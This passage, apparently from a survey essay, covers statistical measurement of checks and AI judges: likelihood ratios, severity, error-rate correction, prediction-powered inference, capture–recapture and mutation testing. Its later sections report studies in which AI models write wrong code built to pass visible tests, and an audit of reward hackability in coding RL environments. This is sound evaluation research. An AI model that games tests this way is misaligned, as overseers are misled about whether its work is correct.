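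When the grades are kept separate, "good" is worth 5.9 bits, "doubtful" 2.0 and "bad" −4.2. At *p* = 0.5 the mutual information is 0.66 bits, more than either check provides alone. The average gain on correct work rises further, to 4.0 bits. Check A loses information because it treats "good" and "doubtful" as the same verdict, although "good" is much stronger evidence. Merging two grades loses no information if their likelihood ratios are equal.

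Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI judges in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. A language model that scores an attempt at a task computes a probability for each possible score and usually reports only the most probable one. A judge that assigns nearly all its probability to 5 and one that splits it between 4 and 5 may therefore both report 5. Kwok and colleagues instead calculated the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. They also averaged over repeated evaluations and several criteria. The judge needed no further training.

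Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task. It rose from 73.1% with one score level to 77.5% with twenty. The ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging sixteen evaluations reduced this to 5.5%, while the weighted scores never tied.

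Part of that improvement comes from breaking ties, because this definition of accuracy counts a tie as a failure. The separation between good and bad attempts, measured as the average score gap divided by its standard deviation, improved only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.799.

One of their examples allows a closer look. Two AI agents had each rewritten a slow database query. The successful one compared its results with those of the original query on the real database, and the other never did. Kwok and colleagues had the judge evaluate this pair 100 times with each method:

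| Method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The jump from 12 to 69 right answers overstates the improvement, because tossing a coin to settle the ties would have given the ordinary judge about 56. If these frequencies were the methods' general error rates, a comparison would carry 0.12 bits with the most probable score, 0.11 with the five-level average and 0.22 with the twenty-level average. Ties carry no information, but they don't mislead, and the ordinary judge was right all twelve times it picked a winner. The five-level average probably loses its advantage because the table records only which attempt scored higher, not by how much. These figures all come from a single pair of attempts, which Kwok and colleagues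 picked as an illustration.

The broader results are more convincing. On 500 pairs of robot videos, the weighted score was higher for the video with more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary judge. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, running sixteen evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and splitting correctness into three criteria raised it from about 76% to 78.3%.

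None of this violates the data-processing inequality. Kwok and colleagues note that a finer scale gives the judge no new information about an attempt. The information was already in the model's probabilities, and the ordinary judge discarded it by rounding. Repeated evaluation likewise removes noise from each reading, and it helps less as more of the remaining errors are ones the judge makes every time.

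### Severity

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects to measuring evidence by likelihood ratios alone. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The claim must agree with the data, which here means that the work passes the check. It must also be very probable that the work would have done worse if the claim were false. A claim that meets both conditions has passed a *severe* test.

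For an accept-or-reject check and the claim "this work is correct", the probability in the second condition is 1 − *f*, the detection rate. Acceptance by A therefore has a severity of 90%, and acceptance by B has a severity of 99%. Severity depends on the claim, so the same data can test one claim well and another badly. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1 degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 98%, compared with 84% for the claim that it is above 151 and only 16% for the claim that it is above 153.

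A low *f* isn't enough to make an acceptance good evidence. If a check accepts 2% of correct work and 1% of wrong work, an acceptance provides only one bit of evidence, because the check rejects 98% of correct work as well as 99% of wrong work. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a study of scientific reliability, therefore uses the likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, as a "severity-like" measure. A high ratio does guarantee a low *f*. Since *t* can't exceed 1, a check with a ratio of 60 must have an *f* of at most 1/60.

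Unlike severity, Bayesian measures depend on the base rate of correct work. If only 1% of the work is correct, an acceptance by B has a severity of 99%, but the accepted work is more likely wrong than right (the precision is 38%). Mayo would reply that severity is meant to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. For someone about to deploy the code, the probability matters more. Mayo's framework allows prior probabilities when they are real frequencies, and the base rate of correct work by an AI author is such a frequency if someone has measured it.

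They also differ in how they treat the process that produced the verdict. Suppose someone runs a randomly varying version of check B up to twenty times on a wrong piece of work, stops at the first acceptance and reports only that. If the runs err independently, the chance of an acceptance is 18%, so the severity drops from 99% to 82%. Counting the reported acceptance as 5.9 bits would seriously overstate how much information it carries.

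A Bayesian can avoid this mistake by demanding the full record. One acceptance after nineteen rejections adds up to about −19 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against the work. The dispute is over whether the plan still matters once the record is complete. On the Bayesian view that Mayo criticises, it doesn't, because the likelihood ratio is the same whether the person planned twenty runs or stopped when the result looked good. Mayo thinks the plan matters because a flexible one can make an impressive result likely even when the claim is false.

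Bayesians have a good answer when a check's error rates are known. The chance that a wrong piece of work ever reaches a combined likelihood ratio of 60 is at most 1 in 60, no matter how someone decides when to stop checking. Mayo accepts this kind of bound, but only for two fully specified hypotheses, fixed in advance, one of which must be true. The bound doesn't apply if someone decides what to claim after looking through the results.

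In some textbook cases the two approaches give the same numbers. The data scientist Corey Yanofsky points out in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that Mayo's severity values for examples like the water temperatures equal the Bayesian probabilities under standard neutral priors. This left Yanofsky unsure whether severity adds anything.

### Which errors a check misses

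Mayo's other objection is harder for a Bayesian to answer with more bookkeeping. A likelihood ratio compares a claim with a rival, and the rival may not cover all the ways the claim could be false. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90% are white by an infinite factor, though it hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, a test suite may easily distinguish a correct patch from one that does nothing, but still pass a patch that handles only the most common case.

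Turing knew about this problem. In his paper, he imagines three messages that all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th, and calculates odds of about 60 to 1 that this is a fixed rule of the cipher. He then admits that the argument is "to some extent fallacious", because it considers only two explanations, a fixed rule and pure chance. The cipher might instead choose from four pairs of letters and have happened to pick VG all three times.

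A check is measured against whatever wrong work the answer key contains, so any calculation in bits depends on that choice. An adversary makes the calculation harder. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that see only a few selected features of each image. One program selects features to help the classifier, and another selects them to mislead it. From the classifier's error rates with each program, Turan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the mutual information between the helpful features and the correct label. The derivation needs two further assumptions, about how features are correlated and how strong the misleading program is, and in general nobody can estimate either from data. They therefore use the bound to motivate their method and do not report it as a measurement.

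Even with a perfect answer key, bits don't show which errors get through. Two checks could each accept 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work but miss different errors. The first might miss 10% of every kind of error, while the second misses all omissions, which make up a tenth of the wrong work, and catches everything else. An acceptance from either check carries 3.2 bits, and the two checks have equal mutual information at any given base rate. But an acceptance from the second check is no evidence that a paper is free of omissions. *The Certainty Bound* acknowledges that its ratio leaves this out, because severity in Mayo's sense also depends on the specific error the test was meant to detect. Applying Mayo's concept to a check would require measuring a separate *f* for each kind of error.

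## How are a check's error rates estimated?

The calculations so far assumed *t* and *f* were known. In practice somebody has to measure them, usually by running the check on work with an answer key and counting the check's mistakes. The count covers a limited number of pieces, so the true rates may differ noticeably from the measured ones.

### Counting mistakes on labelled work

Suppose the answer key contains 500 wrong pieces of work, and check A accepts 50 of them while check B accepts 5. The measured value of *f* is 10% for check A and 1% for check B. An exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates consistent with each count. The upper end of a 95% interval is the *f* at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many false acceptances or fewer, and the lower end is the *f* at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. The interval runs from 7.5%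 to 13.0% for check A and from 0.3% to 2.3% for check B.

B's interval is narrower than A's in percentage points but much wider relative to its estimate, and the relative width determines how uncertain the likelihood ratio is. If *t* is known exactly, A's ratio lies between about 7 and 13, and B's between about 26 and 185. An acceptance by B could therefore carry from 4.7 to 7.5 bits.

A very good check may make no mistakes at all on the test set. The probability of accepting none of *n* wrong pieces is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *f* that is still plausible:

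*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. If a check accepts none of 300 wrong pieces, its *f* is below 1% with 95% confidence. With a single false acceptance, the same claim takes 473 pieces, and with two it takes 628.

The usual plus-or-minus formula fails when there are no false acceptances, because it gives an interval of zero width. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much an estimate varies, fails in the same way. Arawjo (2026) simulated many interval methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and warns against the bootstrap for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

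The rule of three also limits how much evidence a test set can demonstrate. Since *t* is at most 1 and the upper limit on *f* is at least about 3/*n*, the test can support a likelihood ratio of at most *n*/3, or log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/3) bits:

| Wrong pieces tested, none accepted | Upper limit on *f* | Most evidence the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 300 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
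| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 19.9 bits |

Each extra bit doubles the number of wrong pieces needed. The check also has to be a good deal better than claimed to be likely to pass. A check with an *f* of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 wrong pieces without a mistake. To have a 50% chance, it needs an *f* of about 0.23%, and to have a 90% chance, about 0.035%.

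Wrong pieces also get harder to find as the author improves. Finding 300 of them requires labeling about 600 pieces if half the work is correct, and about 6,000 if 95% is correct. Planting errors avoids the search, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. And 300 versions of the same mistake don't count as 300 wrong pieces, because the formula assumes independent draws from the wrong work the author actually produces.

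Confidence in a proof checker like Lean rests mainly on its design, so it can go beyond what any sample would support. (The bug described earlier got past the design too.)

### Correcting the accepted share

Once *t* and *f* are known, the share of work that a check accepts can reveal θ, the author's unknown base rate. Solving the earlier formula for the accepted share, *f* + Jθ, gives

θ = (accepted share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

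Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. If check B accepts 40% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate is that about 66% of all the model's answers are correct (0.39/0.59). If check A accepts 40%, the estimate is only about 35%.

An AI judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees well with human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can score a model 15 points too high or too low. If it scores one model too high and another too low, it can rank them wrongly even when they are almost 30 points apart. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings and that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk is highest when agreement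 is "almost perfect".

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the accepted share. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in that share moves the estimate by ten points. If J is zero, the check accepts correct and wrong work equally often, and the accepted share carries no information about θ.

The rates *t* and *f* are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty when they apply the correction to AI judges. Suppose the check accepts a share *a* of *N* unlabelled pieces, and its error rates come from *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong labelled pieces. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

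[*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + θ²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / J².

Running the check on more work shrinks only the first term. For a model that is right half the time, with 200 labels split equally between correct and wrong work, the 95% margin is ±4.3 points with check A and ±8.3 points with check B, even with unlimited verdicts. Labelling 200 of the model's answers and ignoring the check gives ±6.9 points, a narrower margin than check B gives. Using five sixths of the labels on correct work, where B's error rate is harder to estimate, only reduces B's margin to that of direct labelling.

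Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats direct labelling. For that to happen, a judge that is equally reliable on correct and wrong answers needs a J above about 0.71, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. They then estimated the error rates of seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat direct labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

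On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias from the estimated win rates of six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. In simulations with a *t* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.3, intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the share of work that is correct without dividing by J. It uses a labelled random sample of the same work that the check is judging. In that sample, the accepted share minus the correct share shows how far off the check is on average. Subtracting this difference from the accepted share of the whole collection gives the estimate.

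For example, suppose check B accepts 40% of 10,000 answers. In a labelled sample of 200, it accepts 39%, but 65% are correct. The acceptance rate is 26 points too low in the sample, so we add 26 points to 40% and estimate that 66% of all 10,000 answers are correct.

A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight λ on the check's contribution:

estimate = correct share in sample + λ × (accepted share overall − accepted share in sample).

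Setting λ = 1 gives the original method. Fiedler explains that the best λ falls to zero as J does, so when a check is useless, the estimate uses only the labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not revert to the labels in this case.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the original prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the check is perfect. In their simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

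They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with a tenth of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are close to useless on a 100-point scale. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46 and did little to narrow the PPI++ intervals, since the 40 to 50 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide.

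This comparison assumes that the labels come from the work under evaluation. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because labels often come from somewhere else. For example, they might come from the answers of an older model that was right half the time. Check B accepts 30.5% of those answers, which is 19.5 points too low. It accepts 48.2% of the answers from a new model that is right 80% of the time. Adding 19.5 points gives only 67.7%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 80%. The average gap between verdict and truth depends on the base rate, but *t* and *f* may stay the same from one model to the next.

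Error rates measured on one model's work often don't carry over to another's. In Fiedler's biology example, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49 points behind). PPI++ with fresh labels for each model put it 15 points ahead, which has the right sign but is much too large. Fiedler also shows that if PPI++ uses labels from another model's work, the λ that removes the bias is 1/J, and the method becomes Rogan–Gladen. So the choice of formula matters less than whether someone has labelled work by the model being evaluated.

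*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. An extended version of the method allows the judge's performance to vary across kinds of output.

### How many labels can a check save?

A verdict that correlates with the truth accounts for part of the variation in correctness, and the labels only have to deal with the rest. If the correlation is ρ, then *n* labels combined with unlimited verdicts are worth at most *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when the labels are a random sample and the method treats the check as a black box. For the two invented checks, the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is:

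| Base rate *p* | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.63 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.07 |

Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The bound applies whenever accepting everything would be at least as accurate as using the check. This happens when *p* is above the earlier 94.7% threshold for check A, and above 71% for check B. In the best case under this condition, the check catches every wrong piece but rejects just as many correct ones. Only half of its rejections are then right, so labels are still needed to tell which rejected pieces are wrong.

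In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge could give a probability instead of a yes or no, the factor also rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, but it stayed below 2 for models at least as good as the judge.

The bound depends on the assumption that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where a judge has to know the answer. It's less reasonable for code with a good test suite, and it's false for formal proofs, which are much easier to check than to find. If a check makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the author, the bound rises from 2 to 20.

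Later work has not overturned the bound. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used the Rogan–Gladen correction, which can do worse than using no judge. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct labelling, and the best reduced the number by a factor of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct labelling. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed.

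The bound also assumes that people label a uniform random sample. Choi and colleagues instead grouped answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy had a typical error of 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. A simple random sample would need roughly 30% more labels to match that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. The theorem does not cover such methods, so they may save more labels than the bound allows.

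As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At these thresholds, the judge increases the effective number of labels by factors of 1.67 and 1.25, respectively.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Sometimes there are no labels, only the findings of several reviewers. *Capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many errors none of the reviewers found.

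Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a paper, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the 20 errors the first found. If those 20 are a fair sample, the second reviewer found about half of all the errors in the paper, so there are about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The two reviewers found 25 between them, which leaves about 5. The first reviewer's error recall is about two thirds and the second's is about one half. These recall figures apply to individual errors inside a piece of work and don't give *t* or *f* for accepting or rejecting the whole piece.

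With counts this small, statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version of the formula, (21 × 16)/11 − 1, which gives 29.5. A 95% interval reaches about 36, so there may be 11 errors left instead of 5.

Software engineers have used the method on inspections for decades. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues first applied it to 13 reviews of software features and designs. Nobody knew the true number of defects, which is typical and makes the estimates hard to test.

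The main difficulty is that reviewers tend to find the same easy errors, which increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. If the paper in the example contains ten more errors that neither reviewer can see, the true total is 40, but the two lists don't change and the estimate stays at 30. Something like this happened in Litvak's experiment, where every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that any estimate of the unseen total requires an assumption about dependence that cannot be tested with the data.

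Mistakes in matching have the opposite effect. If two reviewers describe the same error so differently that nobody matches the two descriptions, the measured overlap shrinks. Missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 30 to 37.5. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

Theodoro also mentions an attempt to use capture–recapture with AI judges that looked for label errors. The resulting intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

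### Error rates from agreement alone

*Latent-class models* estimate *t* and *f* for several checks without an answer key by treating correctness as a hidden variable and finding the error rates that best explain how often the checks agree. Dawid and Skene developed a version for multiple raters in 1979, and Hui and Walter developed one for medical tests in 1980.

Whether this can work at all depends on the number of unknowns. Two checks on one author's work have five unknowns: two values of *t*, two of *f* and the base rate. The data contain only three independent facts, because there are four possible pairs of verdicts and their shares add up to 1. The same count for other designs is:

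| Design | Unknowns | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks, one author | 5 | 3 |
| Three checks, one author | 7 | 7 |
| Two checks, two authors | 6 | 6 |
| Four checks, one author | 9 | 15 |

So three checks are just enough. Hui and Walter's design needs only two, but they must judge the work of two authors with different base rates, and each check must have the same *t* and *f* for both authors. The judges in Fiedler's biology example did not meet that last condition.

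The estimate comes from the agreement between checks. If two checks make their mistakes independently, given whether the work is correct, the covariance of their verdicts is

*p*(1 − *p*) × J<sub>1</sub> × J<sub>2</sub>.

Three checks give three such equations, which determine how the three values of J compare. The base rate then follows from how often all three agree. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well, so the analyst must also assume that the checks are better than chance.

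Shared mistakes make these estimates unreliable, because the model assumes that whenever checks agree, they agree because they are right. If three copies of check A always give the same verdict, they all accept the same 525 of the 1,000 pieces in the first example. The model would then fit perfectly with a base rate of 52.5%, a *t* of 100% and an *f* of zero.

Real AI judges are less extreme, but they still share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Asking the same model repeatedly is worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings, and that a standard latent-class model then underestimated error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow. Adding a parameter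 for the correlation made the intervals nearly as reliable as stated. When J is small and the aim is to estimate a base rate, the study recommends collecting more human labels instead of more ratings.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and methods. As a result, it gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. Without any restriction on the checks, any base rate fits the data, because the checks might accept correct and wrong work equally often.

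### Mistakes in the answer key

The mistakes in answer keys described earlier distort the measured rates. Suppose 2% of the pieces that the key lists as wrong are really correct. Check B accepts 60% of these and 1% of the others, so its measured *f* is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 2.2%.

Its likelihood ratio appears to be about 28 instead of 60. Check A is affected much less, with its ratio falling from 9.5 to about 8.1. Even a perfect check would have a measured *f* of 2%, so tests against this key can't show more than 5.6 bits of evidence, however many pieces the key contains. But if a check makes the same mistakes as the key, it looks better than it is, because wrong work that both treat as correct counts as a true acceptance.

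Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four AI models checked every example, and people then examined the 344 where a model's answer differed from the key and three AI judges approved of its reasoning. Of these, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checker, dropped from second to fifth among nine systems.

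Nobody re-examined the other 1,405 labels. Any mistake that all four models share with the answer key therefore remains uncorrected, and the 117 wrong labels found (6.7%) are a minimum. The procedure may also favour systems that resemble the four models. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking but kept similar models in.

This is a case of *verification bias*, which arises when the verdict affects which work gets a reliable label. Most commonly, only rejected work gets a second look, for instance because authors appeal only against rejections. In the example of check A and the 1,000 pieces, a review of the 475 rejected pieces would find 25 correct ones and 450 wrong ones. That result is compatible with any *f* from zero to 54%, since anywhere from none to all of the 525 accepted pieces might be wrong. Assuming that all the accepted work was correct would give an *f* of zero.

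The remedy is to review a random sample of the accepted work as well and scale up the result. A fifth of check A's accepted work is 105 pieces, of which about 10 would be wrong. That implies about 50 wrong accepted pieces in total and an *f* of 10%. Check B is harder to measure because a fifth of its 305 accepted pieces is 61, and on average only one of those is wrong. The estimate of *f* would be zero, 1% or 2% depending on whether the reviewers found none, one or two.

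## What do planted faults show about tests of AI-written code?

When too little wrong work occurs naturally to measure *f*, programmers can break a correct program on purpose and see whether the tests fail. They call this *fault seeding*.

An early use of planted faults, usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s, was to estimate how many natural faults remained in a program. If testers find 60 of 100 planted faults along with 30 natural ones, they have probably found about 60% of the natural ones too, which leaves about 20 natural faults still to be found. This is capture–recapture with the planted faults in place of one reviewer's list. It only works if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones.

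### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978, plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants* or variants, each with one small change, such as `>` turned into `<`. It then runs the tests on every variant. The tests *kill* a variant if at least one test passes on the original program but fails on the variant. Otherwise, the variant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of variants that the tests kill.

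Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose it has two tests, which require `larger(5, 2)` to be 5 and `larger(4, 4)` to be 4. Four variants give these answers:

| Change | `larger(5, 2)` | `larger(4, 4)` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a > b` becomes `a < b` | 2 | 4 | Killed |
| `return a` becomes `return b` | 2 | 4 | Killed |
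| `return b` becomes `return a` | 5 | 4 | Survives |
| `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 5 | 4 | Survives |

The mutation score is 2 out of 4. Changing `return b` to `return a` creates a faulty variant that always returns the first number. It survives because neither test has a larger second number. Adding a test that `larger(2, 5)` is 5 kills it.

No test can kill the variant with `>=`. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it doesn't matter which one the function returns. This is an *equivalent variant*, a correct program written differently. After the extra test the score is still only 75%, although the tests now reject every wrong variant.

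Once equivalent variants are removed, the mutation score is the detection rate on planted faults, and *f* for those faults is one minus the score. In the example, removing them lowers *f* from one third to zero. Equivalent variants are hard to remove because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of variants are equivalent. If they are left in, a perfect set of tests might score between 80% and 95%.

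### Why line coverage is a poorer measure

*Line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, takes less work to measure than planting faults. The two original tests run every line of `larger`, so their coverage is 100% even though a function that always returns its first number passes them. Tests that called the function without checking its result would also have 100% coverage.

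In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes found that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's ability to detect faults once the number of tests is held constant. Larger suites cover more lines and catch more faults, which explains much of the apparent link. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) still cites this result as the reason to distrust coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes measured fault detection with mutation testing, however, so their conclusion depends on whether planted faults can stand in for real ones. René Just and colleagues tested this in the same year, using 357 real faults from five Java programs. Tests that killed more variants also tended to detect more real faults, even when coverage was equal. For 73% of the real faults, but not the other 27%, extending the tests to expose the fault also increased the number of variants they killed.

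Later work has built on these two studies and qualified them. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication which found that coverage and mutation scores track fault detection only under restricted conditions.

### Variants written to slip past the tests

Rule-based tools plant faults without using the tests, so most of their variants fail immediately. Kiele and colleagues asked whether an AI model could do better if given the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with an average of 7.7 and 3 tests per problem, respectively. They gave a model the problem, a correct solution and the tests, and asked it to write one subtly wrong version that would still pass. They then used a much larger set of tests, withheld from the model, to check whether the version was wrong.

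Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, succeeded on 87.8% of the HumanEval problems when it saw the tests and 12.2% when it didn't. Only 4.4% of the variants from mutmut, a rule-based tool, passed the original tests and failed the larger set. On MBPP, the three figures were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%.

Their counts also give three values of *f* for the same HumanEval tests:

| Source of the faults | Wrong variants accepted | Wrong variants rejected | *f* |
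|---|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 126 | 1,473 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 20 | 143 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 144 | 4 | 97% |

These figures exclude variants that did not run and variants that passed both sets of tests, some of which were equivalent. The tests were the same in every row. An honest author who never thinks about the tests is probably closer to the middle row than the last, but an author that works against the tests could get close to 97%.

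A typical fault that the model wrote with the tests in view failed between 10% and 30% of the larger set of tests, about the same as the other variants, so these faults were not especially subtle. The model had targeted inputs that the original tests left out.

One member of the team also read the 65 variants by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed both sets of tests. Only 9 were equivalent, while 49 had real faults that even the larger set missed and 7 exploited vague problem statements. For example, one HumanEval exercise is to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, but no test searches for an empty piece of text. The larger set is therefore also an unreliable standard for correctness, at least when a model is looking for gaps in it. Only one person made these judgements, and the programs are far smaller than real software.

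### What stronger tests did to published scores

Yu and colleagues used planted faults to improve the tests of SWE-bench Verified. First, an AI model writes new tests, some aimed at lines that the fix affects but no test yet runs. It then writes patches meant to be plausible but wrong, and three models vote on whether each is equivalent to the reference patch. When a wrong patch passes, the system writes a test to reject it, and when an equivalent one fails, it loosens the test responsible.

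In one problem, the patch has to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text, so it must convert any password that isn't text, such as a number. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the average score of the 30 agents fell by 14.6 points. The average fall was 16.5 points on a sample of 150 problems from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, so hard problems do not necessarily have strong tests.

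Adding tests to catch planted faults exposed wrong patches on more problems than adding tests to increase coverage. The first batch of AI-written tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised that to 198, and adding tests to catch planted faults raised it to 251.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. The researchers inspected all 500 problems and found 53 with new tests that required some peculiarity of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before counting rejected patches. Excluding the 53 problems entirely would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of those that had passed.

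These figures give a rough value of *f* for the original tests. Thirty agents each attempted 500 problems, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, the tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, an *f* of about 36%. Even with a *t* of 100%, a pass would provide only about 1.5 bits of evidence. The true *f* could be higher, because the original tests reject some correct patches and the new ones surely miss some wrong ones.

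### Leaky tasks and the false acceptance rate

Many audits report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong solution, which is different from *f*. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (June 2026) had an AI model write wrong patches and ran them against the official tests. The tests accepted at least one wrong patch for 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%) and 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym (25%).

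These figures depend on how hard the attacker tries. On SWE-bench Verified, one round of attempts broke nine tasks, and two more rounds that used the earlier failures broke another five. The attacker made only one attempt at each R2E-Gym task, so Rajan calls the 25% a lower bound.

The share of leaky tasks therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and more effort can only raise it. Kiele and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro up to three attempts per problem and told it what had gone wrong. With one version of their instructions, the model wrote a wrong program that passed the original tests for 163 of the 164 HumanEval problems.

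*f* depends on how often the tests accept wrong work. Suppose a quarter of all tasks are leaky and the author's wrong attempts are spread evenly over the tasks. If the leaky tests accept 4% of the wrong attempts they test, *f* is 1%, as for check B, and if they accept 40%, *f* is 10%, as for check A.

The gap between the two kinds of figure is large in real data. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, re-examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to the contest site AtCoder and it had accepted. An AI agent wrote new tests from the problem statement and one accepted solution. Eight accepted solutions to each problem had to agree on the right output, and a separate program checked that every test input was allowed.

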